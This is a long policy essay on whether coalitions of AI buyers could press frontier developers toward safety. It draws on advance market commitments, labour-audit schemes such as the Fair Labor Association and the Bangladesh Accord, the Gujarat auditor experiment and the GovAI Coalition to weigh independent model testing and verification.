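A megawatt-hour from a wind farm runs a machine as well as one from a coal plant, so a company can switch to renewable electricity without changing how it operates. AI models differ in what they can do, so a customer that moves to a safer developer may get worse results. Meters also record every megawatt-hour, which makes certificates possible. Safety has no comparable unit, and a customer can't easily inspect how a developer trained its model.

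There are thousands of electricity generators, and a power purchase agreement can help finance a new one. RE100's members never had to persuade a coal company to reform, because they could pay somebody else to build a wind farm. AI customers have only a few frontier developers to choose from, and a ten-year contract from a mid-sized business won't finance a new developer.

RE100 can also partly succeed. A member that gets 53% of its electricity from renewable sources has come closer to the goal than one that gets 20%, even if both miss their targets. But a coalition that demands a firm-wide safety condition, such as a delayed release, may get nothing if it applies only half the necessary pressure, because the developer either delays the release for everyone or doesn't.

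## Can advance commitments create supply that does not yet exist?

Power purchase agreements help finance wind farms, which engineers already know how to build. An advance market commitment (AMC) binds buyers to purchase a product that does not yet exist, at a set price, if someone makes one that meets the specification. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed AMCs in their 2004 book *Strong Medicine*, mainly to encourage the development of vaccines for diseases of poor countries, such as malaria.

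### Why sellers wait for a promise

Suppose a company would have to spend $400 million on research and a factory to produce a new vaccine, and each dose would then cost $2 to make. If it expects to sell 200 million doses, it needs $4 a dose to break even. An aid agency may sincerely say that it will pay $5. But once the factory exists, the $400 million is already spent, and the company would rather accept $2.50 a dose than leave the factory idle. The agency has other diseases to fight, so it will probably bargain hard. A company that expects this won't build the factory, and the agency doesn't get a vaccine it was willing to buy at $5 a dose. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

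A binding promise solves this problem by preventing the agency from bargaining later. In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) model a fund held in escrow, which the donor cannot use for anything else. They find that if the donor could redirect the money, the basic design would give the company no incentive to invest.

The buyers also have to settle the specification in advance. Otherwise, they could threaten to reject the finished vaccine unless the price fell. But a specification written years ahead will miss some requirements. A vaccine might pass every test in the contract and still be useless to rural clinics because it needs very cold storage. In Kremer and Glennerster's design, the fund therefore pays only when a country chooses the vaccine and contributes a small share of the price itself.

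Usually, a high price on early doses repays the company's investment, and in return the company accepts a low, capped price once the fund runs out. Without the cap, countries might adopt a vaccine they could not afford to keep buying.

The quantity supplied is easier to get wrong. A $1 billion fund that adds $5 to the price of each dose will subsidise 200 million doses. A company without competitors could build a factory that makes 20 million doses a year and collect the money over ten years, or build one twice as large and collect it in five. If the unspent money earns interest that stays in the fund, the subsidy is worth the same either way, so it gives the company no reason to build the larger factory. Kremer and colleagues recommend tying each company's share of the fund to the capacity it commits to supply.

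The right design also depends on how close the product is to being ready. When trials are nearly finished, the buyers mainly need to get factories built. When nobody yet knows how to make the product, the fund has to be larger because it must also repay the cost of research, and the specification is harder to write.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 children under five a year. They chose a product that was nearly ready. One vaccine already covered the strains found in rich countries, and vaccines for the strains in poor countries were in late trials, according to *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) by Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who all helped design the scheme.

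Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for low-income countries, launched a $1.5 billion advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines in 2009. A company that committed to supply 30 million of the 200 million doses needed each year could claim 15% of the fund, or $225 million. It would earn about $7 on each early dose, half of it from the fund, and no more than $3.50 on each later one. At $3.50 a dose, the $225 million would run out after about 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of the 300 million the company promised over ten years.

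GSK and Pfizer each made a commitment of this size in 2010 and later expanded it. By 2016, Gavi's countries were receiving more than 160 million doses a year. By early 2020, the programme had immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives, although India, the largest eligible country, had joined late and only in part.

The pneumococcal vaccine clearly saved lives, but it is harder to tell how many the commitment saved. Kremer and colleagues compare it with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine did. If it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it.

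This is useful evidence, but it rests on one comparison, and the two vaccines may have spread at different speeds for other reasons. *Unjournal evals advance market commitments*, an outside assessment, notes that the paper did not go through full peer review and that its estimates rely on rough calculations.

Critics thought the fund overpaid. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières campaigned for a price of $5 per child, less than half the $10.50 for three doses at the capped price. Kremer and colleagues reply that the cost of making a dose is the wrong test, because a company may refuse a price that covers this cost if it might not also repay the factory or might lead richer countries to demand a discount. They calculate that the vaccine was worth so much more than it cost that offering $3.50 a dose was better than offering $2 if there was even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse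 the lower price. But they concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less than $3.50, since both kept supplying after the price fell to $2.90.

The fund probably paid more than it had to and probably got factories built sooner. The fund's record is weaker evidence that a promise to buy can lead to an invention, because GSK and Pfizer had already done most of the research. A third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019, but its developer had also received substantial grants.

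The US government's 2020 contract with Pfizer for a Covid-19 vaccine came at an earlier stage of product development. The government agreed to pay $2 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine. However, Pfizer could expect to sell a Covid vaccine to every rich country, and might well have developed one without the contract.

### Frontier's carbon removal fund

When Frontier's members pledged their first $925 million in 2022, only a dozen or so companies were trying to remove carbon dioxide from the air permanently. A group of buyers that included Stripe, Google, Shopify, Salesforce, H&M Group and Anthropic committed a further $915 million in June 2026, according to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026).

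Each member decides how much to spend, and Frontier pools the money and chooses the suppliers. It looks for methods that can store carbon for more than 1,000 years, could eventually cost less than $100 a ton, and could remove at least half a billion tons a year. These criteria do not specify a technology, so a company can qualify by spreading crushed rock on fields or filtering carbon dioxide from the air with machines.

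Young companies usually get a prepurchase, in which members pay in advance for a small quantity. For example, members might pay $500,000 for 500 tons and lose the money if the method fails. Larger suppliers get an offtake agreement, a contract to buy future output and pay on delivery. For example, members might promise $40 million for 100,000 tons. They owe nothing if the supplier doesn't deliver, but the supplier can show the contract to investors in the meantime.

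By October 2026, members had contracted to buy 1,835,427 tons for $679 million, or about $370 a ton, according to Frontier's *Progress* dashboard. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5%. A low figure is normal while plants are under construction, and almost 70% of those deliveries came after November 2025. But Frontier (2026) told its buyers in a January letter that many suppliers had delivered late or fallen short in 2025. Some had trouble with equipment, while others had to wait for verification or for somewhere to store the carbon dioxide.

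Prices have not yet come down. Contracts signed since November 2025 average about $415 a ton, compared with about $363 before then. The increase may be because the newer contracts cover less mature methods, but prices are still far above $100 a ton.

Frontier now counts hundreds of carbon removal companies. It can't take credit for all of them, because Microsoft and several governments were also spending on carbon removal. But it was the first offtake customer for five of the seven companies that received offtakes in 2025, and few of these companies had other obvious buyers. Frontier is therefore better evidence than the pneumococcal fund that a promise to buy can create new suppliers.

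It is less clear who will buy from these suppliers later. Poor countries wanted the pneumococcal vaccine and only needed help to pay for it, whereas few companies or governments need carbon removal for themselves. Frontier estimates that removing enough carbon would cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year. It plans to spend the new money on eight- to ten-year contracts with about 10 to 15 suppliers, in places where government policy will probably pay for removal by the time the contracts end.

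### Microsoft's purchases and pause

Microsoft bought far more carbon removal than Frontier's members did. By mid-April 2026 it had contracted for 36.4 million tons, or 78.5% of all disclosed purchases of durable removal, according to CDR.fyi data reported by ESG Dive. Frontier's buyers came second with 4%. Microsoft's *Updating our Carbon Removal Portfolio* (2026) gives a higher total of more than 78 million tonnes since June 2023, presumably because it also counts forests and other less durable methods.

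On 10 April the news site Heatmap reported that Microsoft was pausing its carbon removal purchases. A day later, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026) cited one source who said that Microsoft staff had given financial reasons. Bloomberg's *How Microsoft Spooked the Global Carbon Removal Market* (2026) reported that Microsoft had shelved contracts under negotiation with at least three developers. Microsoft responded that its programme "has not ended" but that it might adjust the pace or volume of its buying.

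Microsoft did buy again. Enki AI's *DAC Market Dynamics, Microsoft’s 52 Mt Portfolio, Bio Circ Deal*, a vendor's blog post that credits the news site ESG Today, describes a deal for 650,000 tonnes in May. Servan (2026), in *Un accord symbolique pour Microsoft dans la course au climat*, reports that Microsoft agreed in June to buy almost 37,000 tons from the Indian company Alt Carbon. Together, these deals come to less than 3% of the roughly 26 million tons Microsoft contracted for in 2025.

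Other buyers have filled only part of the gap. In September Google agreed to buy a million tons of removal by 2040 from a project in Brazil, according to The Straits Times' *Google agrees biggest carbon-removal deal yet, aims to scale new model* (2026). In December the European Commission announced that 24 companies in a buyers' club it supports had signed or planned deals for more than 390,000 tonnes, worth over €120 million, according to The Brussels Times' *€120m pledged for carbon removal in EU-backed private sector push*. At $370 a ton, Frontier's two rounds of funding would together buy about 5 million tons, less than a fifth of what Microsoft contracted for in 2025.

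The pause probably did the most harm to companies that were planning large plants. Rink (2026), in *Durable CDR Market Update*, found that buyers other than Microsoft and Frontier's members made 17% of purchases but received 90% of the tons delivered so far. Suppliers that could already deliver therefore had other customers. Existing contracts also seem to have held, since a corporate sustainability head quoted by S&P Global saw no widespread attempts to renegotiate them.

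Johnstone, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary demand for Carbon Dioxide Removal*, call the market's reliance on a few buyers "a critical vulnerability". Microsoft could do more for the industry than Frontier because of its size, but suppliers had no claim on purchases Microsoft had not yet signed for.

A pooled fund reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. About $1.16 billion of the money pledged to Frontier was still uncontracted in October, and a start-up without a contract probably couldn't force the members to spend it. The vaccine donors gave suppliers more security by signing legally binding agreements, and the World Bank guaranteed the payments, so one donor backing out could not empty the fund. An AI coalition could get some of the same protection by holding members' money in escrow and capping each member's share of the total.

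### What could an AMC buy in AI safety?

Nobody appears to have launched an advance market commitment (AMC) for AI safety tools so far. Some funders have offered grants instead. For example, Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* invited applications to modify AI chips, or the software that runs on them, to make it easier to verify how people use the chips. Grants suit early research because they fund the attempt even if nothing useful comes of it. Under an AMC, the funder pays only for a result, so it doesn't have to guess which team will succeed.

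An AMC works best when the promised money is large for the supplier. Frontier's entire $1.84 billion equals about eight days of Anthropic's revenue at October's run rate, but a much smaller sum could finance a company that makes verification equipment. If 200 customers that each spend $5 million a year on AI added 2% to that spending, they would raise $20 million a year, or $100 million over five years.

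A buyer coalition could direct an advance commitment toward hardware that confirms which model handled a customer's request. Customers want to know that they are getting the model they paid for, but the means of checking "remain meager", according to IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*. The paper compares AI to the used-car market before cars had odometers. Some of this technology may be available fairly soon. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify compliance with some AI agreements using existing hardware.

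A coalition could write a specification for such a device. It might require that the device slow the model by no more than 5% and that an independent laboratory be unable to fool it in three months of trying. Because customers don't own the computers on which the models run, they would have to promise a premium for AI services that use the device, and a cloud company would have to agree to install it.

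Audit capacity is more like the pneumococcal vaccine, because outside evaluators already exist and the buyers would mainly want more of them. The coalition could pay evaluation firms to keep enough staff and computing power to test, say, ten new models a year within four weeks of a request. It should pay for committed capacity rather than per audit, because a firm paid per audit might stay small and let developers queue. With shorter queues, sample condition (c), outside testing before release, would delay developers less, so a smaller coalition could get them to accept it. But evaluators would still need the developer's permission to test a model, and even a good audit may not establish everything buyers want to know.

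Interpretability tools, meant to reveal how a model works internally, are much harder to specify. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), current techniques cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings to other parties. A coalition could have outsiders plant flaws in test models, then pay for any tool that finds 90% of them. But a company might build a tool that passes this test and still misses flaws that arise naturally in training. Members could guard against this as the vaccine scheme did, by releasing the subsidy only when a customer chooses the tool and pays part of the price. Until somebody can write a convincing test, grants are probably a better use of the money.

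A coalition could also promise to buy a model that an independent body has certified to a standard. The hold-up problem is mostly absent here, because a frontier developer can already sell its model to thousands of other buyers. The promise would have to make certified models more profitable than uncertified ones, which is difficult when a developer already sells all that its limited computing capacity allows. The promise might appeal more to a smaller developer that needs customers, but such a developer may not be training the models that worry the coalition most.

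The coalition should expect suppliers to lobby over the specification, whatever it buys. Kremer and colleagues warn that companies with a nearly finished product will press for rules that include their own approach and exclude their rivals'. A frontier developer might ask for a certificate based on the tests it already runs. The coalition must also decide whether to reward one supplier or several. Dividing the money weakens the incentive to be first, which matters for an invention that is still far off. But several firms would be safer for audits, since a single approved auditor could raise its prices or grow too close to the developers.

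### Why an AMC cannot buy a halt

A fund could in principle pay a developer to halt when a model crosses a danger threshold, as sample condition (d) requires, but it would struggle to define what it was buying. Buyers can count tons of carbon removed or vaccine doses delivered, whereas paying for a halt means paying for a release not to happen, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer would have released the model otherwise. Anthropic has already delayed training a model over security concerns without any such payment, so a fund might pay for delays that developers would have chosen anyway.

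The payment could also encourage companies to build dangerous models, because only developers whose models exceeded the threshold could collect it.

The price would be high and would rise with the developer's revenue. At Anthropic's October run rate and the margin assumed earlier, a single halt that loses 5% of a year's revenue would cost about $2.0 billion, more than everything pledged to Frontier since 2022. Also, a ton of carbon removed in Brazil helps the climate whatever other companies do, but if one developer halts, its rivals can release similar models and take its customers.

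An AMC could still make condition (d) easier to win. The condition requires a halt only while adequate safeguards are missing, so a developer that can buy good safeguards and quick, trusted tests could resume sooner. If such tools cut the cost of a halt from 20% of a year's revenue to 5%, the share of revenue a coalition needs would also fall from 20% to 5%, assuming no leakage.

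## Can buyers police suppliers through a body they pay for?

An advance commitment can pay for more safety testing, but somebody still has to choose the tester and act on a bad result. Clothing brands have dealt with this problem since the 1990s. They buy from thousands of factories they don't own, and some share the cost of an organisation that inspects those factories against a common code.

### How the Fair Labor Association began

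In the mid-1990s, American campaigners and journalists found that workers were making famous brands' clothes and shoes in dangerous factories, often for very low pay. In 1996, President Clinton brought together companies, unions, and consumer and human rights groups to find ways to keep sweatshop goods away from American shoppers, according to the White House's *Anti-Sweatshop Fair Labor Association Names Charles Ruff As Chair* (1999).

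The group announced a workplace code in April 1997, but the unions rejected it. According to *Corporate Social Responsibility and Freedom of Association Rights* (Anner, 2012), the unions wanted a living wage, monitors independent of the companies, and pressure on governments that ban independent unions, such as China's. The companies replied that other brands and retailers would never join on those terms, and they threatened to leave over the demand to pressure governments. The companies then reached a deal with the more moderate non-profits, and the unions walked out. The remaining members set up the Fair Labor Association (FLA) in 1999.

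The FLA's code covers child and forced labour, discrimination, safety, pay, working hours and freedom of association (workers' right to form a union, bargain together and strike). At first, a brand could pick its suppliers' monitor from an approved list, but in 2002 the FLA began choosing both the monitors and the factories they inspected. It accredits brands rather than factories, after reviewing for several years how each brand oversees its suppliers.

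Student activists distrusted an organisation that had brands on its board and depended on their dues. Universities license their names and logos to clothing companies, so students could press the universities to demand something stricter. In 2000 the students helped found the Worker Rights Consortium. Universities and charitable grants fund it, and it takes no money from brands. It mostly investigates workers' complaints, and it names the factories in its reports. It also designed a purchasing programme that US antitrust officials later reviewed.

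The Fair Labor Association (FLA) had 58 member companies in 2025, along with 135 universities and 19 unions and civil society groups, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Companies, universities and civil society hold equal numbers of seats on the board, which now includes a Turkish trade unionist. Member dues supplied $6.9 million of the FLA's $13.1 million revenue. Universities pay some of these dues, but Anner estimates that companies paid about two-thirds of them in 2010.

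Assessors for the Fair Labor Association (FLA) visited 59 factories in 2025, about one for each member company and roughly half as many as in a typical year around 2010. Its president, Jeff Vockrodt, said at a summit in March 2026 that some companies had retreated from their human rights commitments over the previous year, according to the association's *FLA hosts its first-ever Fair Labor Global Summit in Washington, DC*.

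### What the inspectors seldom found

Anner read all 805 factory audits that the FLA published between 2002 and 2010. Of the roughly 14,400 violations in them, 40% concerned health and safety, 31% concerned pay, benefits or hours, and only 5% concerned freedom of association. In Guatemala, the auditors recorded no violations of freedom of association in those years, although independent experts ranked the country among the worst for labour rights.

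The FLA also investigated 19 complaints from outsiders over those years, and freedom of association made up 32% of the violations it documented. This comparison is a little unfair to the auditors, because union supporters are especially likely to file such complaints. Vietnam is a better test because its law did not permit independent unions, so no factory there could fully respect the right to join one. Better Work, an inspection programme involving the International Labour Organization (ILO), recorded a violation at every factory it assessed, while FLA auditors found, on average, a breach of only one of their 24 benchmarks.

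Anner argues that brands want audits to catch child labour and blocked fire exits, because these can ruin a reputation. Brands are less keen on strong unions, which may raise costs and interrupt deliveries. The FLA's staff know that brands can leave for a less demanding scheme and take their dues with them, so the brands don't have to order anyone to ignore unions.

By the FLA's count, factories fully or partly corrected 38.5% of freedom of association violations between 2007 and 2010, compared with an average of 72% for other kinds. The FLA says these violations are complicated and take longer to fix. That explanation has some merit, because a manager can unblock a fire exit in an afternoon. But the penalties also differed. A supplier caught using child labour could lose its contract at once, while the usual remedy for interfering with a union was to write a policy or hold a training session.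 Anner found no case before 2010 in which an audit led to a penalty for such interference.

The clothing company Russell Athletic closed a factory in Honduras during a dispute with its union, and workers said it was trying to get rid of the union. The FLA's auditors interviewed workers in groups inside the factory, for a time with a manager outside the door, and found no proof against Russell. A labour expert from the ILO then concluded that the union was a significant reason for the closure, but the FLA still accepted the company's account. It put Russell under review only after about 110 universities had cut or not renewed their contracts with the company. Russell reopened the factory and recognised the union.

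Other auditors seem to miss the same problems. Human Rights Watch cites an analysis of 21,041 audits across several industries between 2011 and 2017, which also contained few findings on freedom of association, forced labour or harassment. The analysis suggested that visits of a few days may be too short to uncover such problems.

Who the auditors are also affects what they report. In a 2016 study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill found that audit teams reported fewer violations when a member had inspected the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, when all its members were men, and when the supplier paid for the audit. The researchers did not assign auditors at random, so some of these differences may reflect which factories got which auditors. Still, most of the pattern is consistent with familiarity and money making auditors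 lenient.

### Foxconn and the FLA's defence

Apple joined the FLA in January 2012, after worker suicides and a fatal explosion at factories run by its supplier Foxconn in China. It paid $250,000 in dues, nearly 6% of the FLA's total income in 2010, and another six-figure sum for an investigation of Foxconn. While the inspection was still under way, the FLA's president, Auret van Heerden, told reporters that the factories were "first-class".

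The report that followed was harsher than that remark suggested. It had 197 pages, while most FLA audits had fewer than 16. Among the workers interviewed, 43% had experienced or witnessed an accident. Foxconn paid for unscheduled overtime only in blocks of 30 minutes, so a worker who stayed 29 extra minutes got nothing for them. The report also found that managers dominated the union.

Anner's main objection is that the report did not examine Apple's part in these problems. He notes that Apple's demand for new iPhone screens once led Foxconn to wake workers at midnight for a 12-hour shift. The FLA blamed excessive overtime on high staff turnover and gave Foxconn until July 2013 to comply with China's legal limits on hours. In its final check, at the end of 2013, the FLA reported that Foxconn had made nearly all the recommended changes, but that many employees still worked more overtime than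 the law allowed.

Van Heerden defended the FLA's closeness to brands as the source of its influence. He said that a contract with a major brand is more persuasive than local labour law, which is often true where governments have few inspectors. The FLA can also point to results. In 2025 its mediators helped recover $600,000 in unpaid wages and severance after a factory closed abruptly, and employers reinstated 21 union leaders they had unlawfully dismissed. The FLA also secured full back pay for workers at a Thai supplier of Nike after years of stalemate.

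These are the FLA's own figures, but they are easier to check than a claim that a brand has improved its systems. The mediated cases began with complaints, which fits Anner's finding that complaints uncover problems that routine inspections miss. In the Thai case, the Worker Rights Consortium had been pressing Nike for years, so the FLA may have done better partly because it had a rival.

### The Gujarat experiment

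The FLA hires its assessors centrally, but in many industries each company still chooses and pays its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories there had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each hired its own auditor. The factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples, and many auditors apparently made up the readings instead.

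The researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants shortly after the auditors visited. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for fine dust from boilers, but the engineers found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years, with about half of them assigned at random to a new system. Under this system:

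- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors choosing to join can't explain the result.

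The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories polluted less. But the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, and the average fall is only about half as large if the most extreme measurements are capped. The regulator tended to reserve its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, so factories slightly over the limit had less reason to improve.

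Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The changes probably depend on each other. If a factory can still choose its auditor, an auditor known for leniency wins business even when somebody occasionally repeats the measurements. Random assignment removes that advantage, but an auditor whom nobody checks could still invent the numbers or accept a bribe. A low fixed fee would also tempt auditors to skip the sampling.

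The evidence on individual parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately when the engineers had recently checked one of their factories. Higher pay on its own probably did little, since audit firms that earned more under the new system didn't become more honest in their other work.

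The regulator's powers mattered too. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of these factories. An honest audit gave factories a reason to clean up because they believed the regulator might act on it.

### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors working for brands had visited some of the factories inside, but their job did not include checking whether the building was sound.

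The following month, brands and two global union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a binding five-year contract. More than 200 companies eventually joined, and the agreement covered about 1,600 factories. Brands and unions had equal votes on its steering committee, with a neutral chair from the ILO. Independent engineers inspected the factories, and the Accord published their reports with each factory's name and a repair schedule.

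If a factory refused to make repairs, it received warnings, and then every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it. The brands also had to make sure that their suppliers could afford the repairs, and they promised to keep buying from Bangladesh for at least two years. Without these commitments, brands could have demanded expensive work and then moved their orders to another country.

The unions could take a brand to arbitration and ask a court to enforce the award. They brought two cases in 2016 and settled both. One brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at its suppliers' factories. No FLA member faced a comparable risk, because the FLA could do no more than expel a brand.

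By the time the first agreement ended in 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards engineers had first found, although many had missed their deadlines. The Accord had cut off roughly 100 factories. These figures don't prove that the Accord's legal terms led to the repairs. A group of mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, set up a parallel scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which unions did not sign. It reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs by the end of 2018. The two schemes inspected different factories and each counted its own progress, so the higher figure doesn't show that the Alliance was better. But it suggests that buyers who agree to drop unsafe suppliers can get many hazards fixed without giving unions the right to sue.

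The best causal evidence also comes from the Alliance. Laura Boudreau worked with 29 of its member companies on a field experiment in 84 factories. Bangladeshi law already required each factory to have a safety committee of workers and managers, but many ignored it. In about half of the factories, chosen at random, the Alliance enforced the law on its members' behalf. Compliance rose and some measures of safety improved slightly, with no sign that productivity or wages suffered. Better-managed factories accounted for most of the gains.

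Boudreau's experiment shows that buyers can make suppliers obey a rule that the government doesn't enforce. It doesn't test the Accord's structural repairs, which were much more expensive than running a committee. Laurent Bossavie, Yoonyoung Cho and Rachel Heath found that pay and working conditions in Bangladesh's garment industry improved relative to other manufacturing after Rana Plaza. But the government raised the minimum wage in that period, so the two schemes can explain only part of the improvement.

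Since 2020 a national council has run the inspections in Bangladesh, and factory owners sit on its board with brands and unions. Some labour groups worried that this would give the owners too much influence over inspections. The brands' contract with the unions continues as the International Accord, which now also covers Pakistan. A company that buys at least $500 million of goods a year from the two countries pays an Accord fee of $57,750 for 2026, according to the International Accord's *Annual Signatory Fees Year 3* (2025). That is at most about 0.01% of its purchases. Repairs cost far more, and factory owners pay for most of them.

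### Who should audit a developer?

An AI coalition that wanted sample condition (c), outside testing before release, could borrow most of the Gujarat design. It could approve several evaluation firms, assign one at random to each new model, and pay a fixed fee from a common fund. A second firm would repeat some of the tests. If one thorough test cost $1 million, ten tests and two repeats a year would cost $12 million, or 1.2% of spending for a coalition whose members together spend $1 billion a year on AI.

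Random assignment works less well when only a few firms can do the evaluations. An evaluator would expect to evaluate the same developer again soon, and might hope to sell it other services in the meantime. The coalition could bar its evaluators from taking other work from developers, but it would then have to pay them enough to stay in business without it. A developer could also favour lenient firms by giving them more time with the model or better access to it, so the contract should specify the access every evaluator gets.

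Paying the auditor through the coalition doesn't remove every conflict of interest, because buyers may not want bad news either. Brands in the FLA wanted clean reports about suppliers they relied on. A bank that has rebuilt its systems around one developer's model would likewise want the model to pass. Coalition members should therefore not be able to choose the evaluators, edit their reports or delay publication.

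The Accord protected itself from this pressure by giving half the votes to unions, whose members could die if a building collapsed. AI has no obvious equivalent to these unions, because an accident with a powerful model could harm people who have never bought or used it. Seats for civil society groups would help, but Anner found that the non-profits on the FLA's board were its weakest group because they did not represent a wider membership. The coalition could also accept confidential complaints from developers' employees, who may know about a skipped test long before outsiders do.

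The evaluators should publish the name of the model, the tests they ran and whether it passed. They could withhold details that would help someone misuse it. In the years Anner studied, the FLA's audits left out factory names, so outsiders could not check them. An AI coalition that published only an average score for all developers would have the same weakness.

Members should also agree in advance on what happens when a developer fails a test. Under the Accord's approach, the developer would get a warning and a deadline, and members would have to stop buying from it if it missed the deadline. A non-profit that had signed the agreement could take a member to arbitration for buying anyway. Some companies would refuse to join on those terms, as the brands in the 1990s said they would, but a developer has little reason to fear a coalition whose members can ignore a failed test.

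### When there are few suppliers to drop

The threat to leave is the hardest part of the Accord to copy. The Accord cut off about 6% of its factories, and brands could move those orders to some of the other 1,500. But if two of the few frontier developers failed the same test, members of an AI coalition might have to buy from the remaining ones, which could raise prices or run short of computing capacity. Members who foresee this will be tempted to make the test easier or postpone the deadline.

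Garment factories also had more to lose than AI developers do. A factory in Dhaka that lost every Accord brand at once would lose a large part of its market, since the Accord's members included many of Europe's biggest clothing retailers. An AI developer with customers waiting may soon replace the buyers it loses.

A coalition could reduce the cost to its members by refusing only the new model. Members would keep using the developer's previous model until the new one passed, so nobody would have to rebuild their systems around a rival's product. They would need a contract that kept the previous model available, because developers often retire old versions.

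But this also puts less pressure on the developer. Suppose members spend $5 billion a year on the existing model and would spend 20% more if they adopted the new one. By refusing it, they withhold $1 billion a year. At the profit margin assumed earlier, the developer loses $500 million if nobody else buys the capacity, just enough to match the cost of the condition in the worked example. If other customers buy 80% of that capacity, the developer loses only $100 million.

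## Do AI buyers already act together?

American cities have begun to agree on what their AI suppliers must do, as brands had to before they could threaten a factory. In 2023, staff in San José asked companies how their products handled privacy and data, and the companies were reluctant to answer. Staff in other governments had the same trouble. About 50 agencies met that November to work on the problem together, according to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition*.

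The group they formed, the GovAI Coalition, had more than 150 member agencies by March 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies, and that San José's council had just voted to turn it into an independent non-profit. Vendors can join, but the City of San José keeps them out of activities that may involve procurement so that they can still bid for contracts later.

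The coalition publishes a questionnaire and a standard agreement for vendors. Members pick the parts they want, so the documents are a fairly loose common standard.

### What vendors disclose

Vendors describe their products by answering the 23 questions in the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*. The questions cover the data behind a product, its accuracy, its biases and the conditions in which it performs badly. One is whether a customer may refuse a model update and keep using the current model. In the sample answers, from a fictitious company, a customer that declines the update has to stop using the product.

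For *Disclosure or Marketing* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025 and interviewed 19 people from vendors and government agencies. Two of the researchers scored how much each answer disclosed, from 1 to 3. Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score. But 22 got the lowest score for their answers about training data. One vendor wrote only that its data was "collected with proprietary methods".

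Twenty-one of the 39, including some of the same vendors, gave no performance results. Most of these mentioned a measure of performance but gave no number. The vendors that did report results had tested their products on private data, so a city could not use the figures to compare products.

Some vendors saw the FactSheet mainly as advertising, because the coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Vendors also worried that competitors would read anything they disclosed. The coalition's reviewers mostly check whether a FactSheet is complete, not whether its answers are accurate.

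Many vendors couldn't have answered fully even if they had wanted to, because they build their products on models such as GPT-4 and don't know what data the developer used. This is a serious obstacle for a coalition concerned with frontier developers. A city can test a permit chatbot for wrong answers, but neither the city nor the chatbot's vendor can find out how the developer tested the underlying model for dangerous abilities unless the developer tells them.

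Kuehnert and colleagues worked with the coalition's leaders, so they had no obvious reason to make the FactSheet look bad. They still think it is useful for starting a conversation. For example, if a vendor writes that people review the system for bias, the city can ask who these people are and what they check. But the researchers advise cities not to treat a FactSheet as a technical evaluation.

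The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for states to require fact sheets before they award or renew a contract. Vendors would have a stronger reason to answer every question, but their answers might be no better unless an official could reject vague ones.

### Buying outside formal tenders

Even a strict questionnaire has no effect if a city doesn't use it when buying AI. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. From these interviews, they found that cities acquired most AI outside formal tenders, but they didn't count purchases or give a percentage. They recruited participants through personal contacts, and large cities were overrepresented.

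The finding is still plausible, because AI is often cheap. Employees could buy an inexpensive subscription with a government purchasing card or use a free tool without telling anyone. One city piloted a generative AI tool for $5. Cities also accepted donated software or "piggybacked" on a contract that another government had already signed. Vendors also added AI features to software that cities were already using, and some cities couldn't turn them off.

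When cities did negotiate, many vendors refused to cooperate. Some would not say whether they would train their models on the city's data. Others would not report accuracy for each demographic group, or called basic performance figures "proprietary". Johnson and colleagues heard only the cities' side, and some city employees praised vendors that had been open about their products' limits. Still, refusals were common enough for the researchers to doubt that purchasing power alone would protect the public.

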